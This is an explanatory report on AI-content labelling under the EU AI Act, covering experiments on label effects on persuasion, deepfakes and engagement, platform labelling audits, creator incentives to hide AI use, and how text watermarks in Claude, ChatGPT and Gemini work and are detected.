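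A harm label therefore looks better for stopping misinformation, but it is much harder to apply. Software can detect a watermark showing that AI made a picture, but a fact-checker or moderator has to judge whether the picture misleads, and hardly anyone would label their own post "misleading". Article 50 relies on providers and deployers to identify AI output themselves, so it has to use process labels.

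### Why a label may not undo persuasion

A reader may rate a labelled message as less reliable and still agree with it after reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

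The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone in the AI-label group (94.6%) believed the label, but support in that group rose by almost the same amount as among people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). If the label reduced persuasion at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older participants may be an exception, since they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

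Two features of the experiment may have favoured this result. The label called the source an "expert" AI model, which is more flattering than the EU's icon, and the messages were factual arguments, which may persuade readers regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label would weaken a personal story more. On the other hand, they chose policies on which few people hold firm views, which should have made any effect of the label easier to find.

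A British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), found that labels made content seem less accurate, even when it was factually correct. But they did not change support for the policy it discussed, a universal basic income. The two studies had different results for perceived accuracy but similar results for persuasion, which matters more to someone running a political campaign.

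A fake confession is worthless as evidence once viewers know it is fake, so labels might work differently on video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to admit taking a bribe. In their main experiment, 275 Americans watched this video or another version, then said whether they thought Carter was guilty and why. The results below are for four of the seven groups.

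| What participants saw | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake with no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake after a warning that this video was a deepfake | 47.1% |
| Control video, with noise covering the confession | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about half of the video's influence, 39 of the 76 percentage points between the first group and the last. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so these shares are imprecise. But the pattern recurred in a third experiment, in which a vegan influencer appears to confess to eating meat and the warning reduced the share from 87.5% to 56.0%. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining influence, because across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the participants who were warned and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to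 find the person guilty.

The obvious objection is that Carter is fictional. Participants knew almost nothing else about him, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, though participants could also have answered "impossible to say".

In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Everyone read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A deepfake warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed higher than among people who had only read the briefing. Even combined with a voiceover about the witness's fraud convictions, the warning removed only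 about half of the video's effect on those ratings.

These warnings were much stronger than anything a platform displays. In the follow-up, a warning that the content was probably false filled the screen for at least five seconds. A small process label beside a video should have less effect. The studies involve invented people, but *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports similar results from research on politicians, whose support fell even among viewers who suspected the video was fake.

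### Trust in everything without a label

Labels may also make people trust the unlabelled content around them more, which is called the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers believed the remaining headlines slightly more.

The German experiment was designed to test for this effect in images. On a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic), seeing labels on some posts raised ratings of unlabelled posts by 0.019, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.031. Labels lowered ratings of labelled images by 0.091, about five times as much.

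Part of that rise is welcome, because most of the unlabelled posts were real photographs. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled posts by type, ratings rose by 0.024 for authentic images and by 0.011 for AI images. The rise for AI images was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two figures differ.

We can use these estimates to ask how many AI images need a label before labelling does more good than harm. Let L be the share of AI images with a label that viewers see. To be cautious, assume that the full 0.019 applies to the AI images without one. The average change in belief in AI images is then:

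−0.091 × L + 0.019 × (1 − L)

The average change in belief across all AI images is zero when viewers notice a label on about 17% of them. Below that share, the extra trust in unlabelled AI images outweighs the doubt about labelled ones. The threshold rises to about 25% if the extra trust is 0.031, the top of its confidence interval. If a third of AI images carry a label and viewers notice every one, average belief falls slightly, by 0.017. If viewers notice only half of those labels, average belief stays about the same.

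This calculation is only a rough guide. Half of the AI images in the labelled groups had labels, and the effect on the unlabelled ones may be smaller when labels are rare, because people have less reason to assume that someone has checked every image. The average also gives all images equal weight, although an unlabelled forgery may do more damage than a labelled picture of a celebrity.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended, but also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Labelling every AI image would not remove this side effect, because human-made images, such as an old flood photograph presented as today's news,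 can also mislead and would not need a label.

Labels also made participants more hesitant to believe true claims that came with AI images. Together with the British finding on accurate text, this suggests that a health charity could lose credibility by labelling an AI illustration on a correct leaflet. The Debrief reported an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. The increased credibility of false posts conflicts with larger experiments on images, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

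Some evidence points to general suspicion instead of misplaced trust. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a warning that deepfakes exist made people less sure of Carter's guilt even when they watched a real recording of an actor, although it didn't convince them that the recording was fake. In the follow-up by Spearing and colleagues, people who had received a warning also trusted the accompanying voiceover less. But in the British study, labels on particular items did not increase distrust of information in general. Unlike a general warning, a specific label shows people which videos to doubt, so the two could easily have opposite effects on trust in other content.

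### Fewer likes for labelled posts

Labels seem to reduce engagement with posts from creators, brands and influencers. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in another. The labels described the images as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated, while the images themselves stayed the same. Sørensen gives the drop in emotional engagement relative to the human-created version:

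| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | about 24 points | about 46 points |
| Informative, such as a product explanation | about 13 points | about 27 points |

These figures probably overstate the effect of a labelling rule. The comparison posts were labelled as human-made, whereas most human-made posts in a real feed carry no label. Some of the gap could come from people rewarding the human label. Participants also saw the labels clearly and reported their reactions to researchers.

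Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) found that disclosing AI use reduced engagement, both in eight experiments and on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure policy. According to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and likes fell by 7 to 8%. That is a modest loss, though it can't be compared directly with points on a survey scale. People scroll past many labels in a feed, which would shrink the average effect. Creators may also have changed what they posted when they began to disclose AI, which could bias the TikTok estimate but not the experiments.

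The experiments by Carney and colleagues suggest that people respond this way because they feel less of a parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that a follower forms with a creator, and not simply because they dislike AI or think the content is worse. Participants felt less connected partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Disclosures that signalled more effort did less damage.

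This explanation helps reconcile the results with those of Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that the label "AI-generated" had no clear effect on sharing. Their participants saw striking news pictures from strangers, with whom they had no bond to lose. The explanation also fits the larger penalty for emotional posts. It fits less well with a Chinese experiment by Chen, Wang and Hao, who showed 479 people a screenshot of a video introducing a product. Lau reports in *This Video Was Made by AI* that the AI disclosure made people more likely to say they would engage with the video but lowered their opinion of its quality. The increase may be due to novelty, in which case it should fade as AI videos become ordinary.

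In a study by Seeger and colleagues, disclosing AI use only after people had seen the post reduced the penalty by about 13 points for AI-enhanced posts, but made no difference for fully AI-generated ones. EU deployers can't delay the label in this way where Article 50 requires one.

### What happens to sales

The best-known study of AI disclosure and sales found a much larger effect. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial services company received sales calls from either a human or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as skilled staff when customers weren't told what it was, but purchases fell by about 80% when they were told at the start of the call. Customers thought the same chatbot knew less and had less empathy when it was disclosed.

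That experiment is a poor guide to how people respond to labels on content. Customers on the phone could not miss the disclosure, which was about the salesperson, not the product. The experiment also predates ChatGPT by three years, when few customers would have had a long conversation with a capable chatbot. Later studies of content labels have found either smaller effects or large gaps that the labels may not have caused.

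In an experiment by Adena and colleagues, an AI image changed average demand for a news outlet's newsletter very little, but demand fell among readers who recognised the image as AI-generated. This could mean labels would matter more if people noticed them, but the readers who recognised the image may already have been more suspicious of AI.

Computer games offer the most data on purchases. Steam, a large online shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. The disclosure appears on the game's page, where customers decide whether to buy. About a fifth of the games released on Steam in 2025 carried one.

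The firm Game Oracle analysed nearly 10,000 Steam games released between January and October 2025. Steam doesn't publish sales for most games, so the firm used customer review counts as a substitute. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports that games with an AI disclosure averaged four reviews in their first month, about 43% fewer than the average of seven for games without one. After the firm allowed for genre, release date, publisher support and the developer's experience, it put the reduction at around 53%, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam*.

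The label probably accounts for only part of this. Developers who generate their artwork may also have spent less on the rest of the game, and genre and experience don't fully measure that. Players can often see AI artwork in the screenshots and might avoid the game even without a label. Steam also relies on developers to report their own AI use and enforces the rule loosely, so the comparison group must include some games whose developers used AI but didn't disclose it.

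*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found that players rated games that disclosed AI use 11.9 points lower than those in a control group. It does not attribute the gap to disclosure or quality, because the control group consisted of unusually well-liked games. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) compared more similar games and found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of those with a disclosure. This shows that AI use annoys some buyers, but not whether they learned of it from the disclosure or from the game.

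In Game Oracle's breakdown, disclosure made no difference for low-quality games. The gap between games with and without a disclosure was largest for accomplished developers, who presumably had the most sales to lose. Yet some games that used AI extensively, such as The Finals, were very successful. A convincing test would follow the same games as their developers added or removed a disclosure.

### A reason to leave the label off

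If labels reduce likes or sales, they change behaviour and give creators a reason to avoid labelling. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports complaints from developers on Steam that the label alone brings negative reviews, however little AI they used. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic, argued that such labels made no sense when nearly all future games would involve AI. In January 2026 Steam narrowed its rule to AI content that ships with the game, which excludes AI tools used only during development.

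In a simple model, compliance depends on how much of the audience a label drives away and how likely a creator is to be caught without one. Suppose a label loses a creator a share c of their audience. If they leave it off, the platform finds out with probability p and removes the post, which loses the whole audience. Labelling keeps 1 − c of the audience and hiding keeps 1 − p on average, so hiding is better for the creator whenever p is smaller than c. With the 7 to 8% loss on TikTok, a platform would need to catch only about one hidden post in twelve to make labelling the better choice. If the label caused the whole 53% gap on Steam, the shop would have to catch more than half. Fines would lower both thresholds.

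Customers can catch some inaccurate disclosures themselves. Some Steam players compare a developer's disclosure with what they see in the game, and even look up archived versions of the statement. This is possible because a game stays on sale for years and has artwork to inspect. A short video has far less to check, and most viewers move on within a minute.

The engagement penalty also gives people who aren't trying to deceive anyone about an event a motive to avoid labels. For example, a travel influencer might use AI to improve a real sunset. By Seeger and colleagues' figures, an "AI-enhanced" label lowers emotional engagement with that kind of post by about 24 points. If one editing tool triggers the label and a rival tool doesn't, the influencer has a commercial reason to switch.

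## AI labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube

AI labels on social media come either from the person who posts the content or from the platform's software. Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how often posts on the four platforms had such labels in August and September 2026, the first weeks after Article 50 took effect.

### Labels on real posts

The researchers opened new accounts and searched each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "war", "migrants" and "storm", concerned subjects where EU law expects large platforms to manage risks to elections, public security or people's rights. The other five, such as "deepfake", were about AI. Removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several images left 10,722 posts.

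| Platform | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Share of labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |

These shares don't show how thoroughly a platform labels, because nobody knows how many of the posts were AI-generated. X's 1% could mean that it had few AI posts or that it labelled few of them. Three of the researchers therefore examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand, 125 from each platform, of which 100 came from the risk keywords.

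They first looked for clear visual signs that someone had generated a post or altered it beyond ordinary editing. They then decided whether the post met the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, watching it once at normal speed and trying to judge it as a viewer with limited digital skills would. Finally, they recorded any AI notice inside the picture, such as a tool's logo. All three coded the first 50 posts, and pairs coded the rest. The pairs initially agreed on 84% of their deepfake decisions and settled the others by discussion.

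They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 risk-keyword posts. Of those 43, 14 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. Creators may have added some of these labels themselves, so the platforms' own detection may have caught fewer than 14. Deepfakes found through the AI keywords had labels much more often, perhaps because people who write "#ai" in a caption aren't trying to hide that they used AI. Where view counts were available, the median deepfake had 160,000 views.

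The 33% labelling rate comes from so few deepfakes that chance alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 48%, and the numbers for individual platforms are too small to rank them. The annotators must also have missed some convincing fakes, because five posts they had judged unaltered or unclear had AI labels. If people who make convincing fakes also remove the marks that identify them as AI, the true labelling rate is lower than a third. But platforms can sometimes read a mark in a fake that no human would spot, which would raise the rate. The sample also excludes deepfakes that platforms had already deleted.

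Notices inside the picture added little disclosure. Of 141 posts made with AI or other 3D software, 31 had such a notice, but 25 of those already had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption. On 14 of the 31, the notice was only a small Gemini symbol in the corner.

### What happens to a marked file

To test the platforms' software separately from creators' honesty, the researchers made their own AI content. On 21 September they asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. They got 17 files, because some tools made only one of the two. They uploaded each file to every platform that accepted it and checked for a label 24 hours later.

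Platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks that free tools could detect. The other two files came from Luma, which added only a visible logo. Without Luma's files, platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, which is close to the 60% labelling rate for marked items assumed in the invented example at the start.

In most of these failures, therefore, the platform did not read a mark that the file contained. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, and X missed the files from Adobe and the video editor CapCut, although all of these files contained Content Credentials. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of Luma's files, so they can evidently detect some AI output without machine-readable marks.

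Indicator, an online publication, had run a similar test in October 2025, in which five platforms labelled 169 of its 516 posts. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For a fairer comparison, the last column below includes only the September results for tools from those three companies.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | September, Google, Meta and OpenAI tools only |
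|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 | 5 of 5 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 | 3 of 5 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 | 4 of 5 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 | 1 of 2 |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be explained by chance in the sample. The evidence that TikTok improved is weaker, and YouTube's results for comparable tools show no clear change. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March, but in September YouTube missed an OpenAI video. Indicator also found that the result depended partly on the device used to upload the file, so tests from a single account can mislead.

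The September test was close to a best case for the platforms, since nobody had cropped the files, taken screenshots or removed marks. Such changes may explain why the platforms labelled a smaller share of the deepfakes in real posts, though some of those may have come from tools that leave no mark. But the test was ten weeks before the deadline for existing AI systems to comply with the EU's marking duty, so more files may carry marks now.

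Platforms also strip most of the metadata from posts, as the researchers found when they downloaded their own. The signals that survived were mainly those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could detect. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, but the other platforms mostly did not. Someone who saves a labelled video from Instagram and posts it on another platform may therefore upload a file with no readable record of its origin, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. This supports the EU Code of Practice's request that providers use a watermark as well as metadata.

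### From creators' labels to automatic ones

Audits of real posts in 2025 found that labelling depended heavily on creators. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) checked the top search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain. About half of the AI posts on TikTok had a label or another disclosure, compared with 23% on Instagram, where the study found only 13 AI posts. Instagram showed no labels in web browsers at the time, a fault it had fixed by August 2026.

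*Agentic AI Accounts*, a larger study by the same research organisation, AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that produced AI content in bulk. Of about 25,000 posts, 55% had no disclosure. Creators disclosed 42%, either with TikTok's label or in the description, and TikTok labelled 1.4%. Only a tenth of the creators labelled consistently, and about 30% never did.

By August 2026, creators had added only 37% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok, and 42% of those on Instagram. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but platforms clearly do more of the labelling now. YouTube began using a new automatic detection system shortly before July 2026, and posts uploaded from that month on were labelled much more often.

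### What EU law asks of platforms

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Article 35 lists measures they could take, including prominent markings on deepfakes and an easy way for users to declare them. It does not clearly require labels, and platforms can choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

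The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the label when people reshare them. But no guidance under the Act specifies what the label should look like, how accurate detection must be, or what platforms should do when software wrongly labels real footage.

The Act also requires platforms to enforce their own terms. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to label realistic AI video, though Instagram's rule leaves out images. X offers a label but does not require it. Regulators therefore have more to enforce against a platform with a strict rule than against one with none, which does little to encourage platforms to adopt strict rules.

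The AI Act does little to close this gap, because its exemption for personal use may cover a large share of the people who post deepfakes. Legal scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues also think a platform is unlikely to have to remove a post even when a professional user breaks the disclosure duty.

Outsiders can't easily check what the platforms do, either. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the 153 million reports filed under "synthetic media" up to April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions (showing the content to fewer people), and only 1.4 million for labels. This doesn't prove that platforms prefer removal, since they may not report most of their labels, and a post in this category may have broken some other rule. Of the four audited platforms,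 only Instagram and X seem to use the category.

### Who would disclose, and who would hide

While detection is incomplete, labelling depends partly on what creators gain by disclosing AI use. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents an economic model in which each creator can work without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. AI lowers production costs, but viewers value a post less once they see an AI label. The loss varies between creators, so a personal diary might lose most of its appeal while a cartoon about cats loses almost none.

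Let v be the value of an AI post to viewers who don't know that AI made it, and f the fraction of that value left after a label. The platform detects hidden AI use with probability β. A creator who is caught gets the label anyway, loses further trust (a factor k) and pays a penalty p. Leaving out production costs and the platform's commission, which are the same either way, the two options are worth:

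disclose: f × v

hide: β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v

Setting these equal shows when disclosure is the better choice:

f ≥ [(1 − β) × v − β × p] / [v × (1 − β × k)]

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with 60% detection and k = 0.8. Without a penalty, the threshold is then 0.4 / 0.52, or about 77%, so creators disclose only if they would keep at least 77% of their post's value. Given the small loss of likes measured on TikTok, a typical creator there would disclose. The threshold falls to 56% with 80% detection and to 36% with 90% detection.

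Creators also decide whether to use AI at all. The table uses the paper's illustrative values and assumes that AI posts are as good as human ones and cost half as much to make. In the detection-only column, the platform labels the AI content it finds but doesn't ask creators to disclose it. The penalty in the last column equals 11% of the revenue from a human-made post, just enough to stop anyone hiding AI use.

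| | Detection only | Disclosure rule, no penalty | Disclosure rule with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who don't use AI | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| Creators who use AI and don't disclose it | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Creators who use AI and disclose it | 0% | 23% | 36% |
| Platform's income (detection only = 100) | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Creators' total profit (detection only = 100) | 100 | 91 | 89 |

The disclosure rule helps the platform here because it discourages AI use by the creators whose viewers dislike it most. Creators as a group are worse off, since some give up AI even though it is cheaper, and others have to label content they could previously have left unlabelled.

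The result reverses when AI is much better, for example when an AI post is worth twice as much as a human one. All creators then use AI, and the platform's most profitable penalty is zero because punishing them would only devalue its best content. About 77% of creators hide their AI use, and the platform earns about 7% less than with detection alone, so it would prefer no disclosure rule. If AI is so poor that nobody uses it, the rule makes no difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform gains from mandatory disclosure only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both moderate.

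In the model, viewers always see less unlabelled AI content under the rule. The rule raises the average quality of posts when AI is worse than human work, but lowers it when AI is better, because some creators avoid using AI.

Once AI content is good enough for some creators to profit from hiding that they used AI, a more accurate detector reduces the platform's income, because more of its popular posts get labelled and viewers value labelled posts less. A platform could therefore have a commercial reason to tolerate a mediocre detector. The missed marks in the audits fit that explanation, but they fit neglect equally well. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

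The model leaves out some effects that matter for a law. In it, labels don't make viewers trust unlabelled posts more, and creators whose human work is wrongly flagged can clear their names without any loss. It also assumes that every creator faces the same chance of detection, but in practice this depends on the tool. Suppose a creator's post would keep half its value if labelled. If platforms detect a marked tool's output 90% of the time, the creator does better by disclosing, because 50% is above the threshold of 36%. If they detect an unmarked tool's output 60% of the time, the threshold is 77% and the creator does better by hiding the AI use. The creator may then substitute the unmarked tool for the marked one, even if it is slightly worse.

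### Reach and pay for labelled posts

How much a label hurts a creator also depends on whether the platform shows labelled posts to fewer people or pays less for them. YouTube says in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that a label alone changes neither a video's recommendations nor its eligibility to earn money. Cao's *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that Spotify has likewise said it does not downrank music for responsible AI disclosure. Cao sees this as a weakness of labels, because AI content that attracts the same attention as human work still earns the same reward at a fraction of the cost.

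A label can still reduce reach indirectly. YouTube's recommendations respond to what viewers choose to watch, as PPC Land points out, so a video that people avoid because of its label will probably spread less. AI Forensics found no relevant correlation between labels and reach on TikTok, which suggests that any effect there is small, at least for accounts that post little except AI content. Some creators removed AI hashtags from their videos for a day, apparently because they worried about losing reach.

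Other platforms restrict AI content itself. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They found that six limited earnings from AI content, including Medium, Reddit and SoundCloud, but none of the four audited platforms did. Medium bars AI writing from its paid programme even if the author discloses it, and doesn't promote articles written entirely by AI. Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026, and LinkedIn has begun to show low-quality AI posts to fewer people, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

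Such restrictions may please users who are tired of AI content, but they discourage disclosure. Snapchat doesn't recommend a video that its creator declares wholly AI-made, but an undeclared one stays eligible unless software detects it. In the model, downranking cuts f to almost nothing, so hardly anyone would disclose without very accurate detection or a heavy penalty. Penalties for hiding AI use are mostly mild. Gao and colleagues found only five platforms, including Instagram and YouTube, that threatened sanctions for repeated non-disclosure, and the usual response was to add the missing label.

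YouTube's rules for correcting labels also favour unmarked tools. Creators can change the disclosure if YouTube's software has only flagged a video as probably AI-made, but the label is permanent if the file contains C2PA metadata showing that AI generated all of it. This is a reasonable way to avoid false accusations, because signed metadata is much stronger evidence than a classifier's result. It also gives creators who want to be able to remove the label a reason to choose a tool that adds no such metadata, or to strip it out before they upload.

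## Text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

Chatbot users, like video creators, can switch to a tool that doesn't mark its output. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, when it had built a watermark for the chatbot's text but had not released it. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the survey in August 2024, and two years later ChatGPT's text still had no watermark.

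OpenAI also had objections unrelated to competition. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the company said in 2024 that people could easily remove the mark, and that at ChatGPT's scale even a low error rate would mean a lot of wrongly flagged text. OpenAI also worried that detection would hurt non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI help with their writing.

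In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text while ChatGPT still had none. This was close to the situation in the survey question, but with the companies' positions reversed.

### Which chatbots mark their text

In the second week of August, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generated and that users could not turn this off. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies in the company's own apps, in its programming tool Claude Code, and in other companies' software that uses Claude through an API (a connection between programs). EU law covers only output used in the EU, but Anthropic marks text worldwide. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company said it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region".

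OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October and limited it to the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Over the following weeks, the company planned to add the mark to text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for eligible EU users on every plan. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI named neither the models nor the conditions for eligibility. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the watermark will eventually become the default worldwide, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

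Google has watermarked text in the consumer versions of its Gemini chatbot since 2024, long before Claude or ChatGPT had text watermarks. It uses a method called SynthID-Text and has released the code for others to use, InfoQ (2026) reports. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content but kept the invisible one (Bonk, 2026).

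The EU's 2 December deadline applied to systems on the market before August. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, notes that these included most of the chatbots people had used that summer. By November, 14 of the 18 Claude models on Anthropic's list had text watermarks, both in its own products and through cloud companies such as Amazon. The other four, all older, had only one of the three forms of marking on the list. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's blog, still described OpenAI's ChatGPT watermark as "rolling out" on 6 November, and it is uncertain whether every eligible user had it by the deadline.

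An American who dislikes Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT and get unmarked text. Someone in Germany who switches should get OpenAI's watermark instead, once OpenAI has finished its rollout. A software firm that builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's API gets unmarked text by default, while one that builds on Claude's API gets marked text and cannot opt out.

### How the pattern gets into the words

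A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could just as easily be "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the ordinary random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match.

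SynthID-Text chooses the next word through a knockout tournament. In a simplified one-round version, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary, as if by tossing a coin, and the candidate with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, either may win.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%. Half the time the model draws the same word twice, and that word scores 1 half the time. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the winner scores 1 unless both have a 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. The chance that the chosen word scores 1 is therefore:

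0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

In unmarked text, the chance is 0.5. The detector looks for this small surplus of ones. The scores change with the preceding words, so the model does not acquire a general preference for "grey". The key may score "grey" higher in one sentence and "overcast" higher in the next.

The surplus depends on the model having more than one likely next word. After "2 + 2 =", the model might give "4" a probability of 99%. Two draws would then differ only about 2% of the time, and the chance of a 1 would be 50.5%, almost the same as in unmarked text. Arithmetic, names and much computer code therefore carry little of the mark. If Claude only corrects the grammar in a person's letter, only the corrections can carry the mark. A translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. Anthropic marks translations and source code even though the EU's guidelines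 don't require it.

OpenAI designed textGrain to address a side effect of some earlier watermarks, in which the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time because the key completely determines each word. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, explained the alternative in an interview with the newspaper *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, and the answer can still vary under any one key. textGrain sets a budget for how much the key may reduce this variation. A bigger budget strengthens the watermark but makes repeated answers more alike.

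### Why length matters

A detector has to decide whether a text contains more ones than chance would explain. In an unmarked text of n words, the expected number of ones is n/2, and the standard deviation is √n/2. If the detector counts k ones, the distance from chance in standard deviations is:

z = (k − n/2) / (√n/2)

In a marked text of 200 words, 62% of the words, or 124, might score 1. An unmarked text of that length would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the marked text is 3.4 standard deviations above chance. Only about one unmarked text in 2,000 would score that high. A marked text of 50 words with the same share would have 31 words that score 1. An unmarked text of that length would average 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the marked text is only 1.7 standard deviations above chance, and about one unmarked text in 17 would score that high.

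The detector's operator must also choose a cut-off. To flag no more than 1% of unmarked texts, the simplified detector must require at least 117 ones in a 200-word text or 34 in a 50-word text. Marked texts that average 62% ones would reach the cut-off about 86% of the time at 200 words, but only about 23% at 50. The EU Code of Practice exempts very short texts for this reason.

OpenAI's published results follow the same pattern. Rijo reports that the detector, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower" because the model has less choice of words.

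Independent results for SynthID-Text are worse. Nemecek and colleagues ran Google's public version on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All results in the table use the same 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark and text | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology passages (OpenAI's test) | about 80% | about 95% |
| SynthID-Text, prose from Gemma (Nemecek and colleagues) | 39% | 59% |
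| SynthID-Text, prose from Llama (Nemecek and colleagues) | 39% | 56% |

The comparison doesn't show that textGrain is better. Nemecek and colleagues used different models and prompts. They also used a simple detector that averages the scores, although Google has released a more advanced one. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison. Neither test shows how often Anthropic's detector finds the mark in Claude's text, because outsiders don't know the strength of Claude's watermark or the detector's cut-off.

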